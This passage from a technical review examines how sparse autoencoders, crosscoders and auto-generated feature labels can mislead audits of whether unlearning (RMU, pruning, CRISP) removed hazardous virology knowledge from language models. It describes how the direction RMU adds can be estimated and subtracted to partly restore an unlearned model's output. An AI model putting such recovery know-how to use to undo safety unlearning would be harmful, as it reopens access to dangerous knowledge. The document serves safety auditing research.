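where $F$ is the set of features active at the token. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 features are active in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means that they share only about 18. The authors conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate. Some of the turnover may come from the SAE itself, since two moderately different vectors from a single model would also activate somewhat different features, and a comparison of that kind would show how much. Either way, a topic feature can go silent in a model that the dictionary reconstructs well.

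### General damage can silence features

Pruning is a useful test because it damages a model without targeting any topic. It sets a share of the weights to zero so that the model takes less compute to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers the strength of each weight's inputs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied published SAEs, made for the intact models, to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

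| Model and pruning | Unexplained variance | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, intact | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Magnitude, 20% of weights | 0.015 | 10.2 | 94 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B, intact | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
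| Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

Removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B by magnitude pruning cut the usual feature activity per token by about 60%. An auditor who looked only at virus features in this model would probably find most of them weak or silent and might conclude that someone had unlearned virology, but general damage alone can produce that result. Damage can also make more features active. Pruning half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda raised the number of active features by a quarter, so some of the activity in a damaged model may be new and unrelated to what the model used to know.

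The model with 4.5 active features per token is so badly damaged that a developer would not release an unlearned model in that state. At 20% magnitude pruning, where the model still works to some extent, the number of active features fell by only about a tenth. But an unlearned model can work well on ordinary text and still produce gibberish on the forget set, so the more heavily damaged model may be the better comparison for forget-set readings. As a control, the auditor could apply the same unlearning method to an unrelated topic, such as cybersecurity, and check how much the activity of the virus features falls on virology text.

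Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on Wanda-pruned models up to 50%. For Gemma 3 1B, this is hard to accept as it stands. The pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, so it can no longer predict text, yet only 0.024 of the variance is unexplained. At 30%, Wanda has a lower reconstruction error than magnitude pruning but a much higher perplexity. Reconstruction error is probably so low because a few directions with very large variance dominate it. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on activations rescaled to unit variance. On the intact model, these left 0.367 unexplained with 64 active features, while the published SAE left 0.011 with about 11. If a few large directions account for nearly all of the variance, an SAE can reproduce those directions and still miss much of the model's knowledge.

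A higher error also doesn't always mean that the dictionary is out of date. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili found that SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B did nearly as well on Wanda-pruned versions of those models as SAEs trained on the pruned versions (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Some activations may be harder to reconstruct, in which case a new dictionary won't help much.

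### Why RMU is a hard case

Arditi and Chughtai studied how RMU's target, the long random vector $c\,u$, affects activations inside Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the original and RMU models have similar activations in the early layers. At layer 8, where RMU applies its target, the activations diverge sharply and the RMU model's suddenly become much longer. A signal unrelated to the question then dominates the unlearned model's residual stream.

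To estimate the direction of this signal, Arditi and Chughtai ran both models on a set of hazardous prompts and subtracted the original model's mean activation from the RMU model's. They then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations at every layer. The activations returned to roughly their normal length, and the model wrote coherent text again. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the edit recovered only about 45% of the lost score, compared with 71% on biology. One prompt asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug. The original model named one, and the RMU model produced little but blank lines. After the edit, the model wrote fluently but still didn't name the mutation, saying instead that none was known. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU repurposes neurons that used to contribute to hazardous answers to produce the unrelated signal instead, which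 would destroy their old contribution. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

A rough calculation shows what the signal could do to a dictionary. Suppose the RMU model's activation is $h + c\,u$, so the topic information in $h$ is untouched. The input to feature $j$ then shifts by $c\,(w_j \cdot u)$. For a random unit vector $u$ in $d$ dimensions, this shift averages zero across features and has a standard deviation of

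$$\frac{c\,\lVert w_j \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and Farrell and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 100 to 400 on its chat version. With $c = 200$ and encoder weights of length 1, the standard deviation is $200/48 \approx 4.2$. A virus feature with a value of 3 would then have about a 24% chance of falling to zero. If each of the 16,000 or so other features normally sits 5 below its threshold, about 1,900 of them would switch on, compared with about 59 active on a typical token. In an SAE that keeps only the 64 largest values, the cut-off would rise to about 6. The virus feature would then usually read zero even if its own input had hardly changed, because unrelated features would fill all 64 places. These estimates are only illustrative, because real encoder weights vary in length and real activations are not random.

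The auditor can reverse much of this by removing the estimated direction $\hat{u}$ before the vector enters the encoder:

$$h_{\text{clean}} = h_{\text{new}} - (h_{\text{new}} \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

This also deletes the part of the original activation along $\hat{u}$, but for a random direction that part is usually tiny relative to the whole. If the virus features come back after this step, the layer still encodes the topic despite the added signal. That would not show that the unlearned model can use what it encodes, because its later layers still receive the full vector. The same shift would affect a linear probe trained on the original model's activations.

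The signal may also appear on harmless text. Khoriaty and colleagues trained their RMU models with Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and they note that these models may have learned to scramble activations on biology in general. An auditor should therefore check for the signal on harmless biology text as well as on Wikipedia text. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a drop in ordinary biology features for the removal of dangerous knowledge.

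### Reporting the reconstruction error

No published work seems to measure how well an original language model's SAE reconstructs the activations of its unlearned version. The closest evidence comes from image generators. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines methods that suppress a concept by multiplying its SAE features by negative numbers while the model runs. The original activations had lengths of around 100, and after the intervention some reached 1,000. In one model, half of the altered activations lay outside the range of the original ones. This shows that unlearning can push activations well outside the range the SAE was trained on, but the figures don't carry over to RMU or gradient ascent, which change the model's weights instead of editing its activations directly.

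The easiest remedy is to report the reconstruction error next to every feature reading, which requires no training and uses only activations the auditor has already collected. The error should be reported separately for each model, and for forget text and retain text. Suppose the original activations have a variance of 100 on both kinds of text and the SAE leaves 20 of it unexplained, an error of 0.2. If RMU then adds a constant vector of squared length 400 on forget text and the SAE captures none of it, the error on that text rises to $(20 + 400)/100 = 4.2$. On an equal mixture of both texts, the error is only $220/200 = 1.1$, because half of the tokens are unaffected and the gap between the two groups adds to the variance. On retain text it is still 0.2, so an auditor who reported only that number would give the false impression that the SAE fits the unlearned model well.

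If error on forget text rises a lot, silent features are close to worthless as evidence of removal. A small rise is weaker evidence than it appears, as the pruned Gemma 3 model shows. The error is also a poor measure for a narrow topic, because one person's biography may account for so little of the variance that losing all of it hardly changes the total. A dictionary with lower error isn't always more useful, either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs made for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

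### Training a new dictionary and matching it to the old one

If the old SAE no longer fits, the auditor can train a new one on the unlearned model. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Continuing from an existing SAE takes far less. Kissane and colleagues trained their base-model SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model and got reconstructions about as good as those of a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The adapted SAE also worked on the very long activations that the original had failed on, so this approach is attractive for RMU models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAE weights from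 one model to another by fitting an affine map (a matrix and an offset) between the models' residual streams. Starting from a transferred SAE can halve the compute needed for training.

The next step, matching the new features to the old ones, is harder. A common method compares decoder directions by cosine similarity. Borobia and colleagues count two features as a match if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity is at least 0.7. When they trained several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random starting weights, fewer than 4% of the features matched. An auditor using this method could therefore report that more than 96% of the features had disappeared even if unlearning had changed nothing.

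These SAEs saw only 1.5 million distinct tokens. Longer training might make the features more stable, but more data won't necessarily help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens can recover 99.5% of a Gemma model's performance, compared with 99.7% for one trained on 500 million. It also warns that similar scores don't guarantee the same features. The SAEs in that comparison used about 1,700 to 1,900 features per token, far more than Karvonen and colleagues recommend, which makes good reconstruction much easier.

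Borobia and colleagues found that 50 to 80% of features matched between an intact model and a lightly pruned one, compared with 4% between SAEs trained on the intact model. They take this large gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But a pruned model can't resemble the intact model more closely than the intact model resembles itself. The SAEs with more matches must have had something else in common, most likely their random starting weights, since the researchers used the same seed as their reference throughout. An auditor should therefore start the new SAE from the old one, or at least from the same seed. A direction might then stay in the dictionary only because training never moved it, so the auditor should also check that the feature still activates on forget text. A second SAE trained from the same start on the original model would show how many matches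 to expect when nothing has been unlearned.

Their results on rare features are more encouraging. After magnitude pruning at 30%, 76% of the rarest fifth of features in Gemma 3 1B had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Features for a narrow topic are rare in general text, so they may hold up better than average under general damage. But an unmatched feature can still matter. Setting the 100 worst-matched features to zero, one at a time, changed the model's output about as much as doing the same to the 100 best-matched features.

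A dictionary trained on the unlearned model can also reveal features that the original's dictionary lacks. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that retraining a model without even a tiny fraction of its data can lead it to learn qualitatively different features. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one would then need features that the original never had. The original's dictionary would show these only as reconstruction error or odd activity in other features, so successful unlearning could look like a bad fit. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich also tested eight unlearning methods and found that models with good scores on standard measures often failed to recover the retrained model's features.

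### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a single list of feature values and a separate decoder for each model. If $h_o$ and $h_u$ are the activations of the original and the unlearned model at the same token, then

$$z = f(h_o, h_u), \qquad \hat{h}_o = D_o\,z, \qquad \hat{h}_u = D_u\,z$$

and training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Each feature has one direction in $D_o$ and another in $D_u$. This would solve the case in which unlearning rotates the virus component out of the original SAE's reach, because a crosscoder can learn a single virus feature that has the old direction in one model and the new direction in the other.

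The activation of a crosscoder feature says little about persistence, because the encoder receives both models' activations and the feature may be active only because of the original's. The auditor has to look at the decoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the relative decoder norm,

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\,o} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\,o} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\,u} \rVert}$$

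where $d_j^{\,o}$ and $d_j^{\,u}$ are the feature's directions in the two models. A value near 1 means that only the original uses the feature, which is what removal should look like, and a value near 0.5 means that both do.

The design of a crosscoder can bias this number either way. A feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features, which could make removed knowledge look retained. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, their version found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also raised more false alarms. They consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for safety work, but in an unlearning audit such a false alarm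 would make a retained concept look removed, which is the more dangerous mistake. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty in early crosscoders could also make a concept present in both models look specific to one.

RMU would probably cause problems for a crosscoder too. The unrelated signal appears in the unlearned model whenever the text is hazardous, and the original's hazardous-biology features are active on the same text. A crosscoder can lower its loss by using the signal as the unlearned model's direction for those features, which would then look shared. They would be shared in the sense that the unlearned model still distinguishes hazardous text from other text, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it retains the facts.

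### MNEME

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, applied crosscoders to unlearned language models. Their method, MNEME, predicts which other abilities a model has lost. For each pair of models they trained a crosscoder on layer 14, with roughly 98,000 to 120,000 features, using 200 million tokens of general text and none of the data used for unlearning. The crosscoder gives each feature a salience score at each token,

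$$s_j = z_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\,o} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\,u} \rVert^2\right)$$

and keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, about 100 per token on average. The crosscoders explained more than 95% of the variance. This shows that a newly trained dictionary can fit an unlearned model, but it doesn't tell us how the original's SAE would have done.

To find out whether a feature has become stronger or weaker, MNEME uses latent scaling, a technique from Minder and colleagues. It reconstructs the activation without feature $j$ and asks how much of that feature's direction would best fill the gap. For the original model,

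$$\beta_j^{\,o} = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert h_o - \hat{h}_{o,-j} - \beta\, d_j^{\,o} \rVert^2 = \frac{d_j^{\,o} \cdot (h_o - \hat{h}_{o,-j})}{\lVert d_j^{\,o} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}_{o,-j}$ is the reconstruction without the feature. The same formula gives $\beta_j^{\,u}$ for the unlearned model. If both directions have length 1 and the coefficient falls from 5 to 1, the feature contributes a fifth of what it did before. If the lengths differ, the auditor should multiply each coefficient by the length of its direction, since a coefficient of 1 on a direction half as long contributes half as much.

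The language model Llama 3.1 70B describes each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Another step reduces each description to a subject such as chemistry or law and pairs it with the closest subject in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The researchers applied RMU to Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, which lowered their WMDP scores to about 30%. In this experiment they used decoder lengths instead of latent scaling because the lengths already separated the features clearly.

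They then checked MNEME's predictions against the MMLU subjects on which each model had become worse. For example, Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 26% on professional medicine, and Zephyr-7B fell from 65% to 44% on computer security. Kassem and colleagues report that the predictions were 96% accurate for Llama 3.2 3B, 92% for Llama 3 8B and 98% for Zephyr-7B, although their chart shows 88% for Zephyr. Random guessing scored 47%, and GPT-4o, guessing from the unlearning topic alone, scored between 41% and 47%.

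"Accuracy" here has an unusual meaning:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{degraded subjects that MNEME flagged}}{\text{all degraded subjects}}$$

This measure, usually called recall, doesn't penalize false alarms. A method that flagged every MMLU subject would score 100%, and random guessing scores 47% because it flags about half of them. For a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, the model had really become worse at 91.5% of the flagged subjects, but the researchers don't report this share for RMU. Some of the losses are also tiny. Zephyr's tenth-largest drop, in jurisprudence, was 3 questions out of 108, which could easily be chance.

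Even a perfect score on MNEME's benchmark would not show whether the model still knows dangerous biology, because the benchmark measures damage to subjects that should have survived. MNEME also looks for features that changed on general text, while an audit for leftover knowledge needs the features that did not change on the forget set. A more relevant result is that the features' decoder directions became shorter as the amount of forgetting rose from 10% to 50%. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning progressively suppresses or removes features of the original model, but length alone doesn't show whether a feature was suppressed or removed. They also report in a preprint that retraining on text with high activations partly reversed the side effects, so at least some of the lost ability was easy to recover.

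A crosscoder could also be used to audit the target knowledge. The auditor would add a lot of forget-set text to its training data, because general text contains too little about a rare topic for the crosscoder to learn detailed features. The auditor would then compare how much each topic feature contributes in the two models on held-out forget-set text. Each unlearned model would need its own crosscoder, so comparing twelve unlearning methods would mean training twelve crosscoders. Unless they shared a starting point, feature 9163 in one would have no particular connection to feature 9163 in another.

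## How far can feature labels be trusted?

An auditor can use a dictionary with tens of thousands of features only if each feature is labeled with what it responds to. Language models now write most of these labels, because they are cheap enough to cover whole dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at 200 dollars per million features. A wrong label can make an auditor overlook a feature that matters, or mistake ordinary activity for leftover knowledge.

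### How language models write and score labels

Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma and Llama models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens and listed their activation values. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, read this material and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Neuronpedia's labels come from a similar procedure. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote the site's default labels, though the site also has labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

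A scoring model can test a label by using it to predict where the feature will fire. In the oldest test, simulation, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The median scores for features of Gemma 2 9B were as follows, where random guessing gives about 0.5.

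| Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama's label for a feature of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama's label, from the strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama's label, from all levels of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Label written by a person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

People did no better than Llama, so a more capable labeler may not help much. Many features may have no short description that fits.

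A detection score of 0.74 is also weaker than it sounds. Half of the test passages activate the feature, but most features are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary text. If the label errs 26% of the time in both directions, and one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, then only

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.001}{0.74 \times 0.001 + 0.26 \times 0.999} \approx 0.3\%$$

of the passages that fit the label will activate it. The label will do better on forget-set text, where the topic is common, but a score from evenly balanced passages doesn't tell the auditor how much better.

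A label's fuzzing and detection scores can also differ widely. One Gemma feature, labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label was accurate enough to pick out the right words within a passage, but not to pick out the right passages. Detection is the more relevant test for an audit of a topic such as virology.

Newer labelers try to improve on this procedure. *SAGE* (2025) criticises labels written in a single pass because they go untested and often fail to describe features that respond to several patterns. Its system proposes several descriptions, tests them on the SAE and revises them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, without example texts. But the model learns from a filtered set of Neuronpedia labels, and its main score measures agreement with labels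 of the same kind, not whether they are correct. *SAEExplainer* also starts its training from Neuronpedia's default labels, so both systems could learn to repeat Neuronpedia's mistakes.

### What the strongest examples hide

Labelers often see only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but did worse on weaker activations, especially the weakest.

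For one feature, the examples that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths showed that the feature also responded to zones, cushions, and the words "buff" and "Buffy". The broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. For a feature about food, however, sampling the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. The label from the strongest examples described food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests. An auditor could generate both kinds of label for each topic feature and keep the one that predicts better on new text.

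Weak activations matter more in an unlearning audit than in most other uses of SAEs. If unlearning lowers a feature's activation from 8 to 1 on virology text, the remaining activation is in the range that the feature's label describes least well. By running the original and unlearned models on the same text, the auditor can check whether the weak activation is on the same tokens as before. On new text, an activation of 1 may come from one of the feature's other meanings.

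Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes Gemma towards words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. They score such features by raising the feature's value, letting the model write a few tokens and measuring whether that text makes the label easier to guess. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. If auditors discard every feature whose label scores badly on input text, they may lose some that directly shape the model's answers.

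### Flowers and financial crises

The case closest to an unlearning audit comes from CRISP, an unlearning method. Ashuach and colleagues chose virology features for it by their activity and looked up the Neuronpedia labels afterwards. Of the top ten target features they list for layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, five have labels about infections, vaccines, health crises or the COVID-19 pandemic. The labels of the other five seem unrelated to biology.

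| Feature | Neuronpedia label (shortened) | Tokens it promotes most | What the researchers found it also responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4008 | Flowers and their seasonal behavior | exitRule, disambiguaz, msgTypes | Viral replication, genome transcription |
| 11127 | Financial crises | crisis, unfolding, gestern | Poisoning, terrorist attacks, missile alerts |
| 12333 | Economic inequality | billions, nations, nation | Not discussed |
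| 3197 | Ongoing processes and commitments | perpetuity, continual, maintenance | Not discussed |
| 13170 | Codes or identifiers | fv, bv, WV | Not discussed |

An auditor who searched the labels for viruses or disease would have missed features 4008 and 11127, and probably the other three. The problem varies between dictionaries. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, all ten target features have biological labels.

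Ashuach and colleagues suggest that either the SAE blends several concepts into one feature or Neuronpedia's descriptions are too limited. If the label for feature 4008 is merely incomplete, an auditor could fix the problem with a better label. But if the feature really responds to both flowers and viruses, its activity is not a reliable sign of virology under any label, and it could stay active on text about flowers even after unlearning had removed everything about viruses. Feature 11127 may be a simpler case. It promotes "crisis", "unfolding" and the German word for "yesterday", so it may represent emergencies in the news, of which financial crises are only one kind.

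The three features that the researchers don't discuss may have little to do with virology. A feature can be more active on virology abstracts than on other biology abstracts because the two kinds differ in style or format. CRISP lowered Gemma's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 55% to 30%, but it suppressed many features in several layers at once, so this result doesn't show whether any particular feature mattered.

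Labels can also make a feature look more relevant than it is. Two features in the same layer have labels about cancer treatment and tumor growth. Both belong to a group that is frequently active on both virology and general biology, which the researchers describe as mostly formatting and structural elements. A search for medical features would return these two, and they would probably stay active after unlearning for reasons unrelated to medicine.

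### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary may have no single feature for a concept because it has split the concept into several narrower features. A virology feature in a small SAE could become separate features for influenza, coronaviruses and retroviruses in a larger one. Researchers measure splitting with the first letters of words, where they know the right answers. In the test that *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they find the feature that best identifies words starting with a given letter, then check whether adding more features raises the F1 score. If it rises by more than 0.03, they count the letter as split. They require only an F1 score above 0.4 to say that a feature represents the letter. A feature that never fires on words starting with other letters would pass even if it missed nearly three quarters of the words that start with the given letter.

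Larger dictionaries also have more features that hardly ever fire. Paulo and colleagues ran two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens and found that about 10% of features fired fewer than 200 times in the SAE with 16,000 features, compared with about 30% in the one with 131,000. The 30% fell to 15% on text closer to the SAE's training data, so the choice of text explains part of the rarity. An auditor checking a narrow topic often needs rare features, but the labeler has few examples of them to work from.

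In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces a case in which a first-letter feature unexpectedly failed to fire on a word while another feature carried the letter information and influenced the model's output. SAEs with few features active per token tended to learn first-letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while SAEs with many had the opposite problem. The cleanest features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 100 active per token. Tuning such settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

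Absorption could even make a general feature more active after unlearning. Suppose a feature labeled "viruses" fires on viruses except influenza, because the encoder gives it a negative weight on the influenza direction. If unlearning removes the influenza component from the activations, the negative weight no longer suppresses the feature, and it may start to fire on influenza text. An auditor would see the virus feature become more active even though the model had lost information. Auditors can avoid misreading this increase by examining related features as a group, including narrow ones whose labels mention only one virus.

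### Other training seeds and untrained models

Borobia and colleagues found that SAEs that start from different random weights share few features, so labels don't carry over from one dictionary to another. The SAE's settings also affect which concepts get a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an artificial test with 128 known directions, in which an SAE that kept 20 values per input recovered 98.4% of them, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. A topic feature that turns up in several dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of training, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this doesn't confirm what the feature means.

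A more basic worry is that features can look meaningful even if the language model has learned nothing. Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE does not test this, because the language model underneath it was fully trained. Heap and colleagues (2026), as described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, randomised the language model instead. In several settings, aggregate interpretability scores were similar for random and trained models. One likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word a distinct vector. An SAE could then learn a feature for the word "virus", and a labeler could describe it correctly, in a model that has learned nothing about viruses. An auditor can repeat the labeling and scoring on a randomly initialised copy of the model and give little weight to any score that the copy matches.

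### Features that match but never fire

Researchers sometimes look for a concept's feature by estimating the concept's direction in activation space, for example with a linear probe, and taking the closest SAE dictionary entry. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether an entry that matches in direction also affects the network's output as expected. Bal used a small synthetic network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on this network and counted a feature as recovered if at least one entry had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it. Bal then turned on one feature at a time, set the matching entry to zero and measured the effect on the network's output.

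Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of recovered features in a degraded SAE, and 9% in a well-trained one, had no causal effect because the matching entry never fired when the feature was present. The 77% is misleading because it refers to 17 of all 22 matched pairs, most of which fell short of the 0.90 bar for recovery. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a later run with stricter controls on randomness, 18 pairs in the degraded SAE passed, and 3 of those (17%) never fired. The well-trained SAE's rate was again 9% (2 of 22). Even these rates are uncertain, because the share of features that the degraded SAE recovered rose from about a tenth to 18 of 22 between the two versions. The ground truth is also entirely synthetic, so none of the percentages carry over to language models.

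The degraded SAE had 13 entries active at a time instead of 4, and its average reconstruction error was about 30 times lower. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a dictionary's features correspond to the right concepts.

In the well-trained SAE, both of the failures had a cosine similarity above 0.999. The network had stored two features on the same axis, pointing in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is $(1, 0)$, feature B is $(-1, 0)$ and the SAE has learned the direction $(1, 0)$. If the encoder weights point the same way and the offset is zero, then

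$$z(A) = \max(0, 1) = 1, \qquad z(B) = \max(0, -1) = 0$$

The SAE's direction matches both features perfectly if we ignore its sign, but its entry never fires for B. Setting the entry to zero therefore has no effect when B is present. Forcing it to a negative value strongly increased B's output in Bal's network, so "no causal effect" holds for removing the feature but not for pushing it negative.

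In an unlearning audit, a feature chosen by its label may not fire on virology text in the unlearned model because it never fired on that text in the original. The auditor can rule this out by checking that every chosen feature fires on forget-set text before unlearning.

Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the matched features never fired. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Eight prompts of each kind give only a rough estimate of a concept's direction, which may explain why many concepts had no match. The SAE may also lack a separate feature for many of them.

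### When the dictionary has no feature for the target

An SAE is most likely to lack a feature for the target when the target is one person, such as one of TOFU's invented authors. A public SAE learns its features from the model as it was before fine-tuning on TOFU, so it is very unlikely to have a feature for any of them.

Zehavi and colleagues found that a standard SAE's features are only weakly selective for individual authors, even when its training data includes those authors. They trained one on activations from the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia text, then measured each feature's selectivity, the ratio of its activity on one author to its activity on background text. The five most selective features for each author had an average ratio of about 1.9.

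Their alternative, SCALPEL, which they published in September 2026, is an SAE that they train to tell each author apart from the background. They rewrite each author's questions and answers as biographies, encyclopedia passages and other formats, using 16 templates, then translate the results into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates, titles and relationships stay the same throughout. The SAE has two encoders, one for structure that all texts share and one for features specific to a target. Besides the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, training minimises a contrastive loss at each token $i$:

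$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}$$

$A_i^+$ sums the similarity between the token's feature values and those of other tokens about the same author, and $A_i^-$ does the same for background tokens. The loss is low when tokens about one author activate the same features and background tokens activate different ones.

In the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the similarity gap is the average cosine similarity between two tokens about the same author, minus the average similarity between an author token and a background token.

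| SAE | Mean selectivity of the top five features | Similarity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.9 | −0.01 |
| Contrastive, with a single set of features | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| SCALPEL | 24.5 | 0.43 |

Given equal amounts of author text and background text, a feature with a selectivity of 1.9 has about 66% of its activity on the author text, and one with a selectivity of 24.5 has about 96%. Zehavi and colleagues also subtracted the feature in each of 50 author-feature pairs from the model's activations. Subtracting more selective features generally made the model forget the author's facts with less harm to other knowledge, though this didn't hold for every feature.

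SCALPEL's training links its features to the target, so an auditor doesn't need a language model to guess what they mean. But the training does nothing to separate one forgotten author from another, so several of them may share a feature.

The larger problem is that the features may respond only to the author's name. Every rewritten passage keeps the names and titles, so an SAE could separate the authors from these alone, even if the model had never learned anything about them. An auditor could test this by training the same kind of SAE on a reference model. If that SAE's features were just as selective, they would reflect the text and not the model's knowledge. Zehavi and colleagues fine-tuned reference models for their main experiments, so the comparison should be feasible. They tested SCALPEL only on TOFU and on three models with one to about two billion parameters.

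For broader topics, a less specialised approach may be enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that training an SAE on text chosen to contain rare concepts helps it learn features for those concepts. These features would still need labels.

### Checks that make a label usable

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. The evidence is better if the label also predicts where the feature fires on new text, and better still if the new text includes difficult near misses.

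The auditor should run the original model on forget-set passages that were not used to choose or label the features, and read examples from every level of activation. The run takes one pass through the model. It would expose a feature like Bal's that never fires, and it could show that a feature labeled "flowers" also fires on viral replication.

**Near-miss topics.** Ordinary detection tests are easy because they use random passages as negative examples. Paulo and colleagues point out that a random passage seldom contains the words that activate the feature, so it can't show whether the feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest taking negative examples from features with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which many labels could not be used to tell such features apart. The invented numbers below illustrate how much the choice of negative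 examples can matter for a feature labeled "viruses that infect people".

| Text, 100 passages each | Passages on which the feature fires |
|---|---|
| Virology, held out | 90 |
| Random web text | 2 |
| Computer viruses | 5 |
| Bacterial disease | 70 |

The label predicts $90 + 98 = 188$ of 200 passages correctly (94%) when the comparison text is random web text, but only $90 + 30 = 120$ (60%) when it is about bacterial disease. "Infectious disease" would be a better label, so it would not be surprising if the feature stayed active after the model had unlearned virology.

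Finally, the auditor ablates the chosen features in the original model and checks whether the effect fits their labels. Ablating features labeled as virus-related should lower accuracy on virology questions and leave accuracy on bacteriology and history questions mostly unchanged.

A large effect supports a feature's label only if it fits what the label predicts. Khoriaty and colleagues took a feature that Neuronpedia linked to refusal and set it to −500 whenever features for dangerous biology fired. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 59% to 27%. If the label were right, a strongly negative value should have made the model less inclined to refuse. The altered model produced gibberish when attacked with adversarial prompts, which suggests that the huge value had simply disrupted it. The lower score therefore doesn't support the label.

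A correct label can also fail this check, because other features may carry the same information. The auditor can still use the label to describe what activates the labeled features, but has no evidence that the model's answers depend on them.

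## Which unlearning methods leave the features in place?

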